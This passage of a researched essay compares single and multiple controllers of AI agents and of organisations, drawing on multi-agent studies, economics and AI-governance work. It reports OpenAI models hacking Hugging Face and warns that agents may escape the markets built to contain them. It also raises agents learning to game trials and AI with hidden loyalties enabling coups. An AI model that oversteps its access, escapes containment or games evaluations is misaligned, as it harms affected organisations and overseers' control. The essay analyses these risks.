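Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict success rates from the AI model, the task and the design. It explained 37% of the variation in data held back from the fitting. A simpler version, which used only the AI model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added little. The full version ranked designs better and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of held-back cases, although these came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data.

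The paper's main rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule was correct in 15 of 16 cases on the software benchmark and a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks. The peers' gain on office tasks is an exception. The effect behind the rule is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

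All of these results depend on communication using up a lot of the budget that agents could otherwise use for the task. Orchestrated groups took about 28 turns per task and single agents about 7. If messages used no budget, the Minecraft groups would presumably lose less, and the choice between peers and an orchestrator might matter even less than it does now. Kim and colleagues note that agents might eventually share their internal states instead of text, which could change the pattern.

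They also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web benchmark. The earlier findings held in 11 of 15 checks. The best group beat the single agent with every model, by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of the others. But peers beat the orchestrator with one model, lost to it with another and tied with the third. The hybrid wasn't best with any of the three models, though the statistical model had predicted it would be best with all of them.

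*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) used some models from 2026 and got a result that looks better for self-organisation. In one design, a coordinator gave every agent a role and the agents then worked at the same time. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order. Each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided to do nothing. With sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second design scored 14% higher, and two open-weight models gave similar results. Another AI model scored the work on qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

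In this comparison, the agents that chose their own roles could also read each other's work, while the coordinator's agents could not, so either difference might explain the gap. When agents chose their roles at the same time, without seeing what the others were doing, they often duplicated one another. That design scored lowest in an earlier test with GPT-4.1-mini, where the coordinator beat it by 27% and the fixed-order design by 44%. Self-organisation therefore worked well only after somebody had set the order. It also seems to need capable models. In another test, freedom to choose roles raised Claude's score by 3.5% but lowered the score of GLM-5, a weaker model, by 9.6%.

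Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested mixtures of the two approaches. They split problems into parts and sent each part at random either to a team with a manager or to a team whose members passed work among themselves, varying the size of the parts and the share that went to each team. In five of six settings, some mixture did better than using either team for everything. However, they tried thirteen mixtures and only two pure designs. If all fifteen were equally good, a mixture would still come first by luck 87% of the time, or in about five of six settings. This result is therefore no evidence that mixing helps, though some mixtures may be better for particular tasks.

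### Agents that learn to fit together

In the tests described so far, agents coordinate through written messages. In another kind of test, agents share one goal and learn by trial and error how to act together, usually without messages.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated a system with four parts that wear out. One agent looks after each part and decides whether to inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The "price of decentralization" is the extra cost of the agents' decisions compared with the best central plan:

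price = (C − C*)/C*,

where C is the expected cost when the agents decide separately and C* is the cost under the central plan.

If the system works only when all four parts work, the price averages only 0.3%, because each agent should maintain its own part whatever the others do. If any one working part is enough, the price rises to 10.3%. The best plan is then to maintain the two parts that are cheapest to repair and let the other two fail, so the agents have to work out who will do the repairs. The best group of separate agents learned to do this, with two of them taking turns to repair, but its costs were still 6.3% above the optimum.

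A simple game that Bhustali and colleagues also used shows how agents with the same goal can get stuck. Two players each choose one of three actions, and they earn 11 points if both choose the first. If only one of them does, they can lose 30. While they are still learning, each finds the first action risky because the other may not choose it, so they often settle for a safer pair of actions worth 7. A single controller choosing for both players would avoid this problem, as would two players who could make a reliable agreement first. This part of the disadvantage of decentralised control might therefore disappear if coordination were solved.

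Part of the decentralised agents' worse results also comes from imperfect learning rather than from decentralisation itself. Even one of the central learners sometimes maintained only one part when it should have maintained two. The comparison also favours central control because the central plan uses every inspection result immediately and without loss, so the test doesn't measure the value of exact local knowledge. Central control's advantage is also hard to keep in a larger system. Each part can be in three states, so four parts have 81 combinations, while a hundred parts have about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many for anyone to compute the best central plan.

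*Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) compares central and distributed control in a simulated robot made of a line of suckers joined by springs, loosely based on an octopus's arm. A wave of contraction runs along the robot, which moves forward only if the suckers grip at the right moments. With twelve suckers, a robot with a single control centre was about 17% faster than one whose suckers each learned their own rule, and 30% faster than one whose suckers all had to follow the same rule. The control centre could respond to the state of the whole body, while each sucker could sense only the springs next to it.

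The central controller had to learn a value for each of about 8 million combinations of spring states and actions, while an individual sucker had to learn only 8 values. Training the central controller failed for robots with more than fifteen suckers. But two centres, each controlling six suckers, performed almost as well as one, and each needed only about 2,000 values. No higher-level controller coordinated the two centres, so most of the benefit of centralisation came from controlling neighbouring suckers as a group.

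The centralised robots coped better with failures here, although people often expect distributed systems to do so. When one sucker at a time acted at random, robots with control centres lost less than 10% of their speed and fully distributed ones lost about 20%. Gagliardi and Seminara tested only sucker failures, not failures of the control centre, which are what people usually worry about in a centralised system.

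Small tests like these can also give misleading results for technical reasons. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) describes tests in which two simulated predators hunted two prey on a grid. Centralised learning mostly made the predators slower to catch prey. On the larger grid, however, which learning method did better depended on how the program broke ties between equally rated actions, because the agents had never tried most of the joint actions. The agents had passed a basic check that they had learned something, so a researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of tie-breaking for an effect of centralisation.

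### When agents have separate interests

A further problem for agents with different owners is that one may profit by keeping information to itself. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), groups of three AI agents traded an asset that would pay either 1 or 0. Each agent had private clues, and the combined clues were enough to work out the payout. Agents can try to infer what others know from their trades, so in theory fully rational traders would eventually bring the price to the correct value, even without talking. A single controller that could read all the clues would know the payout at once.

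In the two easier versions, the typical market gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 1. In the third it gave 0.73. The hardest version requires an agent to reason about what the others think that others know, and there the typical market gave only 0.5, no better than chance. Newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better in the three easier versions but still failed in the hardest, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often left the price near 0.5.

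Allowing the agents to post public comments did not make the prices more accurate. In 99% of markets, the comments were on average shorter than the agents' private notes for later use, which Galanis interprets as hoarding information. This is weak evidence, since working notes are likely to be longer than public remarks anyway. An AI judge provided better evidence, finding that the agents revealed little about their clues at first and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so the agents revealed more when a market might end and they would no longer benefit from secrecy. But they did the same in markets that they knew would last nine rounds, which suggests they were acting more from habit than from a plan.

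In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate agents do better when they know more about each other. The researchers controlled what the agents were told, so the experiment doesn't measure how much agents choose to withhold. They used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In the main tests, copies of the same model dealt with each other, and each copy had instructions to maximise its own gain.

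In one test, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the greatest possible joint gain when they knew only which goods the other side preferred, but 90.8% when they knew the exact values. Exact values can help an agent find a better exchange, but they also show it how much more it can demand before the other side walks away. With exact values, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6% when it had the exact values, so the effect depends on the model.

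The losses were larger in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one final price. With partial information, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the greatest possible joint gain, and copies of Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. With full information, those figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. Buyers bid too low and sellers asked too much, so trades that would have benefited both sides didn't happen. Blackwell's guarantee about free information didn't cover these agents because each had its own aim, even though they were copies of the same model.

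One owner of all six traders could tell them to maximise the total. Separate owners can't do that, but they may not need to, because with partial information some models came within a few percentage points of the best possible result while each agent pursued its own interest. Erdogan and colleagues also mention giving the exact values to a mediator, who would propose a deal without revealing them. Control would remain decentralised as long as each side could refuse the deal, but both would have to trust the mediator to keep the values secret and not favour either side.

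## How much one controller and many controllers would experiment

A simple example shows more about exploration than these tests of AI agents do. Suppose a café can keep selling its usual soup, which makes £1,000 a month, or try a new curry. The curry makes £2,000 a month if customers like it and nothing if they don't, and one month on the menu is enough to find out.

Say that T months remain and the controller thinks the curry is good with probability p. Selling only soup makes T thousand pounds. A trial makes an average of 2p thousand in the first month. In each of the other T − 1 months, the café sells curry if it was good and soup if it wasn't, which averages 1 + p thousand. In thousands of pounds, the expected gain from the trial is therefore

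2p + (T − 1)(1 + p) − T = p(T + 1) − 1.

With nine months left, the expected gain is 10p − 1 (in thousands of pounds), so the trial is worthwhile only if p is above 10%. A controller that puts p at 5% expects to lose £500, so it never tests the curry. It learns nothing about curry from selling soup, so it will still put p at 5% nine months later, even if the curry would have doubled its income. An owner who puts p at 20% expects to gain £1,000 and runs the trial. If her results are public, everyone else learns from them.

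That favours many controllers. If each of ten owners independently has a 10% chance of being optimistic enough to test the curry, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. If one controller with the same 10% chance decides for all ten cafés, the chance is 10%.

But this comparison assumes that the single controller has to sell the same dish everywhere. If it can test the curry in one café, it risks only that café's takings for a month, and all ten cafés benefit from a success. The expected gain is then 82p − 1, so the trial is worthwhile if p is above about 1.2%. A head office that puts p at 5% expects to gain £3,100. An independent owner with the same belief expects to lose £500, because she doesn't count what the other nine cafés would gain by learning from her trial.

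### Waiting for somebody else to test

Independent owners may also free ride on each other's trials, and so fail to run trials that each would have run alone. Suppose all ten put p at 20%. An owner who tests the curry expects to gain £1,000. If somebody else tests it while she sells soup for another month, she expects to gain p(T − 1), or £1,600, because she never risks a bad month. Whenever p is below one half, each owner would rather somebody else went first.

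Waiting can also cost an owner money, because if nobody tests the curry this month, she expects to gain only £800 by testing it next month. When all the owners reason the same way, each tests with the probability that makes testing and waiting equally attractive. With two owners, that probability is 25% a month, and there is a 6% chance that neither ever tests the curry. With ten owners, it is about 3% a month, and the chance that nobody ever tests the curry rises to 20%. Each of the ten expects to gain £1,000, the same as if she had no neighbours to learn from. A head office with the same beliefs would immediately test the curry in one café and expect to gain £1,540 per café.

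The owners could do equally well by paying one of them to run the trial. If agreements took no effort or money to make, as might be the case between AI agents, free riding on trials should largely disappear. Some owners might still refuse to pay, hoping to see the results for free.

Optimists also reduce free riding. If nine owners put p at 5% and one puts it at 20%, she knows the others won't test the curry, so she does it herself. Even if the nine are right about the odds, her trial is good for the group, and a well-informed head office would have run it too, because each of the nine expects to gain £400 and she loses only £500 on average.

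Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, analysed free riding in a more general setting, where players repeatedly choose between options and learn from each other's results. They also found an encouragement effect. A player may experiment more now because her results will lead others to experiment later, and she wants their results sooner. This can't happen with the curry, since one trial settles the question. It can also fail to happen when learning is gradual. If a single success would prove an option good, players who all behave alike give up on it at the same level of doubt as a player alone would.

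Free riding is less of a problem when discoveries build on one another. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models innovators who divide their effort between exploring, which adds to public knowledge, and exploiting what they already know for private benefit. Shared knowledge grows faster when everyone can use everyone else's discoveries, which makes further exploration more rewarding. Li finds that this feedback can substantially reduce free riding.

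### Copying decisions without the reasons

Separate controllers often see what others decide but not why. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) model people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint that is more likely to be right than wrong, and can see the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them.

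The first person follows her hint. The second follows his if it agrees with her decision, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the evidence is balanced. If both reject the idea, the third person does the same even if his own hint is favourable, since two decisions outweigh one hint. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from his decision and is in the same position as he was. Everyone after that rejects the idea too, however many favourable hints they have between them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. One of their examples is a referee who learns that two other journals have turned down a paper.

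If hints are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a 25% chance that the group settles on the wrong choice. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long queue of people does only slightly better than one person. If just ten people shared their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 10% of the time.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can reverse one. If everyone wrongly adopts the curry, the first month's takings correct the mistake, provided people can see them, but wrongly rejecting it produces no takings that could reveal the mistake.

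AI agents could avoid cascades by passing on their evidence along with their decisions. This should be easy under a single controller, though agents that report only their decisions can still herd. Separate controllers would have to be willing to share their evidence. The AI traders in Galanis's experiment revealed little about their private clues at first.

### How a centre can correct the shortfall

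In American politics, the best-known argument for decentralised experiments comes from Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who said in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Cai and Treisman (2007) recount in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that people have since used his remark before the Court to defend state policies on issues from medical marijuana to jury trials.

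Callander and Harstad (2015) point out in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* that the states Brandeis described as laboratories may choose experiments that are of little use to anyone else, and may do so on purpose. In their model, two districts want somewhat different policies. For example, one may want a more redistributive health reform than the other. Each district picks a version to work on and decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it. Afterwards, each can keep its own version or copy the other's.

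Two neighbouring districts would both do best if they worked on similar versions, since each could then use the other's success. But a district that works on something its neighbour would like gives the neighbour a reason to wait and copy. So each picks a version further from its neighbour's preference than it would itself like, far enough that the neighbour has to experiment too. A café owner doing the same would make her new curry hotter than either she or the owner next door thought ideal, so that the other owner had to invent a different one.

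The distortion can be large. Suppose an experiment succeeds one time in three and costs a quarter of what a success is worth, and a district's loss from a policy is the square of the policy's distance from the district's ideal. If the two districts' ideals are 0.3 apart, the formulas of Callander and Harstad imply that the districts should work on versions 0.17 apart but will choose versions 0.83 apart if left alone.

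A central government can reduce this distortion even if it can only impose one of the two versions on everyone afterwards. It chooses a success over a failure, and otherwise chooses whichever version the national median voter prefers. A district that does nothing may then have to adopt its neighbour's failed policy, which gives it a stronger reason to experiment. In the example, the districts then choose versions 0.56 apart, and both are better off even though they end up with the same policy.

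The centre helps only under narrow conditions. With two districts, experiments must be more likely to fail than to succeed, and the districts must not be too different. With n districts, an experiment's chance of success must be below 1/n (10% for ten districts), because otherwise a district can usually count on another district to produce a policy worth imposing.

Separate districts can also solve the problem themselves if whoever copies a policy pays its inventor. With the right payment, they reach the best possible outcome in the model, which a centre that always imposes uniformity cannot do. However, Callander and Harstad deliberately gave the centre limited powers, and they note that a benevolent and powerful government could order the right experiments. AI agents that could negotiate payments easily would make the decentralised solution more practical.

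### A controller that is sure it is right

A central controller that counts the benefits to all its units should experiment a lot. With a hundred cafés instead of ten, it should test the curry even if p is only about 0.12%. So if a large controller doesn't try an idea that is cheap to test, it must be almost certain that the idea is bad, unless it can't confine the trial to one place or never thought of the idea.

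Such certainty can come from a wrong model of the world, and the controller may never discover the error. Independent owners who all shared that model would have the same problem, but only one of them needs to think differently for the idea to be tested. An AI controller is vulnerable to this error because it can make the same judgement about thousands of ideas at once.

The controller could check its own confidence by testing a random sample of the ideas that it rates as hopeless. If it gives each of a hundred ideas a 1% chance of working and five of them work, it was probably too confident that they would fail and should try more such ideas. It could also let agents with different beliefs choose some of the trials. This is a form of selective intervention, because the controller lets some decisions stand although it expects them to go badly. Both methods require it to fund trials that it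 expects to be a waste of money.

### Ending a project that has failed

A controller also has to stop trials that aren't working. A café chain can use money from its other branches to keep a failing one open. The economist János Kornai saw the same thing on a much larger scale in socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains how it can arise even if the funder cares only about profit.

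Suppose a good project costs £1 million and pays off after a year. A poor one needs a second £1 million and then brings in only £1.2 million. A bank wouldn't knowingly start a poor project, but it can't tell which is which until it has spent the first million. By then, paying another £1 million to receive £1.2 million is better than stopping. People with poor projects know this, and they benefit from finishing them, so they apply for money too.

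Now suppose the first bank has only £1 million, so a second bank would have to provide the rest. The project brings in £1.2 million only if the first bank supervises it closely, and the second bank can't observe this supervision. The first bank supervises less because it has to give up part of the proceeds. If this reduces the expected proceeds to £0.9 million, nobody will finance the second year. Splitting the money between two funders thus makes the threat to stop funding believable, so people with poor projects, who lose out if a project ends early, no longer apply.

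It also discourages good projects that take a long time. In an extended version of the model, capable people can choose between a quick project with a moderate profit and a slow one with a large profit. When all banks are small, they choose the quick project, because nobody would finance the slow one's second year. When banks are large, the slow projects go ahead, and their profits more than cover the losses on poor projects.

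Most of this problem would disappear for a controller whose AI agents shared its goal. An agent that knew its project was poor would say so before spending anything. The problem would remain for projects that people propose, and for agents trained to value finishing what they start.

AI might also weaken the discipline that separate funders provide. In the model, the threat to stop funding is believable only because the second bank can't see what the first has done. If AI agents could show each other exactly how well they had supervised a project, the two banks could agree on close supervision and finance the second year as readily as one large bank. With that much coordination, separate controllers would be as willing as a single one to keep funding a project.

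### When no part can run a trial alone

The head office in the curry example needs only a 1.2% chance of success to justify a trial if it can run it in one café, but 10% if it has to change all ten together. Whether it can test one part separately depends on how it has organised the work. *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2006) compares two ways to organise work under one top manager. An M-form organisation has self-contained units, such as car divisions that each make their own engines and bodies. A U-form organisation has specialised departments, such as one that makes all the engines and another that makes all the bodies.

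A self-contained division can try a new engine and adjust its own car bodies to fit, while the other divisions carry on unchanged. In a U-form company, if the engine department changes first, its new engines have to be fitted to the old bodies, then fitted again when the bodies change. Qian and colleagues prove that such a partial trial is always worse than changing everything at once, even if departments communicate perfectly.

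The U-form company therefore needs a higher chance of success before it will try an idea. Suppose the whole company earns 1 unit a year, preparing both self-contained divisions for a change costs 1 unit, and next year's income is worth 90% as much as this year's. Assume too that communication is perfect and the divisions lose nothing by working separately. Under Qian and colleagues' formulas, the M-form company will try ideas with at least a 10.5% chance of success, while the U-form company requires at least 13.6%. The M-form does better on ideas with a chance between 10.5% and about 34%. Above that, the U-form does better because it avoids preparing two sets of managers.

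The main historical comparison is between the planned economies of the Soviet Union and China. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union divided farming among 11 ministries, and a farm that switched from grain to vegetables had to deal with nine of them. The government launched its land reform nationwide in 1989. China organised its economy mostly by region, and its farm reform began in the late 1970s in a few of its more than 2,000 counties. Household farming then spread from 14% of rural households in 1980 to 80% in 1982 and over 98% in 1984. The Soviet arrangement worked better for steel, where success was more predictable. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons to 102 million in the twenty years from 1947, while China's rose from 13.3 million to 61.6 million in the twenty years from 1969. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence, but the comparison does show that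 a central government can run small trials if its regions can act separately.

An AI controller might find it easier to experiment than a human manager would. Qian and colleagues consider a U-form company that tests a change to one product across all its departments. They think this is unrealistic, partly because the top manager would have to attend to the old and new ways of working at once. An AI controller might have enough attention for both, and because software is easy to copy, it could run old and new versions side by side. It would still struggle if all its units depended on one physical resource, such as a single bakery. Easier coordination makes that kind of specialisation more attractive, so a controller that is very good at coordinating its units may end up with none that it can test separately.

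### China's policy experiments

China has continued to test policies locally before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. Typically, the centre publishes guidelines, then some provinces, cities or counties try the policy, and more join in later rounds. The trials lasted 2.25 years on average. About 54% of the policies became national. The centre abandoned many of the others, usually by letting a failed experiment stop spreading rather than explicitly cancelling it.

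The number of new experiments reached 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local offices from local governments. These ministries ran significantly fewer experiments after the change, as Qian and colleagues' theory predicts.

The central planning agency says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country, but in 80.7% of the experiments the sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. Local politicians' career incentives explain some of this bias. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% increase in a local politician's chance of promotion, and places whose leaders had more to gain took part in more experiments. Ministries also assigned 28.8% more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became their minister. Places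 with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen. Wang and Yang estimate that conflicts of interest between different levels of government account for nearly half of the bias towards rich places.

Local politicians then tried to make the experiments succeed. They spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and those with stronger hopes of promotion increased spending more. Other places did not increase their spending when the policy became national.

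The central government did not fully allow for any of this. If a trial county's income from land sales doubled for reasons unrelated to the policy, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationwide. If a new local leader arrived during the trial with more to gain from promotion (one standard deviation more than the last), the chance rose by 7.1 points. On average, a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites.

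One reform let provinces deal directly with their counties, bypassing the cities in between. Its early trials took place in richer counties, which grew faster as a result. Later rounds included poorer counties, which did worse. Wang and Yang calculate that the reform would have had no net effect on the whole country. The government ended the trials in 2015 and did not adopt the reform nationally. The long series of trials in different places may have corrected the early impression that the reform raised growth.

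A trial that local effort can influence is worth less than the one in the curry example, which always reveals the truth. Suppose a good policy always looks good in a trial, but extra effort makes 30% of bad policies look good too. A policy with a 20% chance of being good before the trial then has only a 45% chance after a successful trial, so a controller that trusted the result would probably be adopting a bad policy.

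Wang and Yang contrast this with the theory of federations, which predicts that states will free ride on each other's experiments and run too few of their own. Local governments whose officials compete for promotion may instead experiment too much. Wang and Yang also cite research finding that the American states that led the way on new policies were not much richer than the others or otherwise unusual. The study doesn't show whether China would have done better without its experiments, or with independent provinces.

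A controller of AI agents could avoid several of China's problems. It could choose trial sites at random, and its agents would have no careers to advance. It could also keep complete records of each site's spending, which would make it easier to separate the effect of a policy from that of extra money. But if it selected or trained agents on the success of their trials, they might learn to choose easy sites and put unusual effort into those trials, as Chinese officials did.

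## Mistakes that cannot be undone

China's central government could let a failed experiment lapse because most of the damage stayed in the places that had tried it. The case for many separate trials depends on damage being contained in this way. If one AI controller's failure can ruin everyone, each additional controller increases the risk.

Suppose five controllers each run one risky trial, and each trial has an independent 10% chance of disaster. If a disaster ruins only the controller who causes it, the chance that all five are ruined is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If any disaster ruins everyone, all five trials must go well to avoid ruin, so the chance that everyone is ruined is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single controller that runs one such trial on everyone's behalf has a 10% chance of ruining everyone in both cases.

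Correlated errors move both figures towards that 10%. A simple way to represent them is to assume that, with probability ρ, all five trials have the same outcome, and that otherwise the trials are independent. The correlation between any two trials is then ρ.

| Error correlation | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

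Chen found correlations of about 0.4 between the errors that AI models from different companies made on test questions. If disasters were as closely correlated, five local failures at once would be about 4,000 times as likely as if they were independent. Other ways of modelling correlation change the figures in the middle rows but not the general pattern.

Even when harm stays local, having five controllers doesn't reduce the average damage. If each controls a fifth of the total and has a one-in-ten chance of losing it, the average loss is 10%, the same as when a single controller has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The advantage of having five is that at least one nearly always survives to help the others recover, so this advantage is small if the survivors can't help.

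The 41% risk comes from the number of trials, so a single controller that ran all five trials would face it too. A single controller is safer only if it runs a trial once where rivals would each have run it, or if it stops everyone after a near miss. But it is also likely to apply its decisions everywhere, so some mistakes that would have been local become widespread.

Most risks lie between the two extremes. If 21% of disasters would spread to everyone and the rest would stay local, five controllers are as likely to cause general ruin as one. With a hundred controllers, the share that makes them as likely as one to cause general ruin falls to about 1%.

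Containment can fail even in ordinary AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. One controller's mistake affected another organisation, though no one has described the effects as irreversible.

### How many people have to agree

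A group can reduce the danger by changing who has to approve a trial. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who judge projects imperfectly. In a polyarchy, any one of them can approve a project alone, while in a hierarchy, every level has to approve it.

Suppose each of two evaluators approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If either can approve a project alone, a good project is blocked only when both reject it, so 96% of good projects go ahead, along with 36% of bad ones. If both must approve, 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones go ahead.

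The better rule depends on how much a bad project loses. Suppose nine projects in ten are good, and each good one gains 1 unit. Requiring both approvals rather than either one blocks another 32% of the good projects and another 32% of the bad ones, so it is worthwhile if a bad project loses more than 9 units. A bad new dish on a menu loses far less than that. If a bad project loses more than 36 units, a third approval is also worthwhile, although barely half of the good projects are then approved. No finite number of approvals would be enough for a project whose failure would cause an unlimited loss.

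Between these extremes, a majority vote of three passes 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, which is better than one evaluator on both counts. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of evaluation.

AI could make evaluation very cheap, but adding evaluators that are copies of one another helps little. If two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.7, requiring both to approve lets through 15% of bad projects, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. A single controller can also drop the second approval when it becomes inconvenient, whereas separate controllers who each hold a veto can't remove one another's vetoes.

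### The unilateralist's curse

When several controllers can each take an action that affects everyone, they are in a polyarchy even if they don't want to be. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, making it public despite the others' objections.

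Suppose that five laboratories, none of them selfish or careless, are each deciding whether to release some research that would do 1 unit of net harm. Each independently estimates the value of releasing it, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release would do good. The chance that at least one of the five thinks so is 58%, and any one of them can release the research by itself.

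The laboratories can correct for this without a central controller. Each could reason that if it is the only one willing to release the research, it has probably overestimated the benefits. If each released only when its estimate was above 0.83 instead of above zero, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%. If the research were worth 1 unit, at least one of the five would still release it 98.5% of the time, compared with 84% for a single laboratory using the threshold of zero.

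The laboratories would do better still if all five shared their estimates and followed the average. The chance of a harmful release would then be 1.3%, or about 8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. Easy communication between AI agents would therefore remove much of the curse, provided that every laboratory abided by the result. A single defector would bring the danger back, and a laboratory that wants something different from the others has no reason to accept their average. Bostrom and his co-authors also discuss deferring to a common authority, which would solve this problem if it had the power to stop a defector.

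Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of the five could block a release, then by the same calculation the group would often suppress good research. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore advise conforming when deciding whether to block an action as well as whether to take one.

### Harm that defences may or may not contain

Bostrom's strongest argument for central control is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one by passing a current through metal between sheets of glass. If a million people could make one, and each had a one-in-a-million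 chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would use it that year would be 63%.

Persuasion can't solve this problem, since it would have to work on everyone. Bostrom therefore thinks a world with such a technology, which he calls a "black ball", would need policing that could stop nearly any individual and global governance that could stop any state. He describes a surveillance system in which everybody wears a device that records them continuously. He doesn't claim that a black ball certainly exists, and he recognises that the same controls could support a lasting tyranny.

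Bostrom's argument assumes that some harms spread however well people prepare, and that the central authority is less dangerous than the invention. In his earlier essay on singletons, he accepted that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. If a singleton had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it might still be worth creating to prevent a 41% risk, but it would not be worth creating to prevent a 5% risk.

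Vitalik Buterin tries to keep harm local instead. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" or "differential". It means speeding up technologies that protect people without anyone having to decide who deserves protection. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, software that people can prove free of certain faults, and systems in which users with opposing views jointly correct false claims. He also thinks places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

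In the five-controller example, the five have a 23% chance of ruining everyone if half of all disasters would spread. If better defences reduce that share from half to a tenth, the chance falls to 5%, which is half the risk from a single controller. However, this works only if defences arrive before the attacks and cover nearly everyone. A filter that protects 90% of buildings against a new disease may help a great deal, but a single undefended way to destroy the atmosphere would be enough to ruin everyone.

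Buterin assumes that a central controller's error would be much harder to reverse than the errors of many smaller ones. But in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that defence might not be enough. If AI became too dangerous too quickly, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. To restrain this large central power, he proposed that big AI chips should need fresh signatures every week from several international bodies, with each signature authorising every chip or none. The signatories could then stop all the chips together, but they couldn't exempt their friends' chips or switch off only a rival's.

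*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) starts from the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in a single agent. Checking each agent separately might then miss the danger. The paper proposes having agents trade inside controlled markets with limited connections to the outside world. Agents would have reputations and leave records that auditors could inspect, and circuit breakers could halt trading if something went wrong.

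Such markets could keep a failure local if their boundaries held, but the Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because capable agents may find ways out that the designers missed. The people who set a market's rules would also have a form of central power over the agents inside. An error in those rules could affect every agent at once, so recovery would depend on somebody outside being able to change the rules or close the market.

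### When the controller is the mistake

A single controller's errors can harm everyone, so they should be treated like any other trial that carries that risk. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. In a centralised system, a very capable decision-maker does a lot of good and a poor one does a lot of harm.

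That variation matters little if good periods can make up for bad ones, but much more if a bad period can be permanent. A controller that has each generation of AI help choose and train the next in effect appoints its own successors. If every generation had a 5% chance of an error that nobody could reverse, the chance of at least one over twenty generations would be 64%. Outside rivals can lower that figure only if they can still resist or replace the controller.

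This worry recurs in the work of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether Western projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, should merge. A merger would end the race between Western companies, which might leave more time for safety. But they thought it could also intensify the race with China, and they weren't sure that a single project would be harder to steal from, since it would be a more valuable target. They opposed a merger mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

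Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar extended the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials. The paper's main concerns are AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties built in by its makers, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

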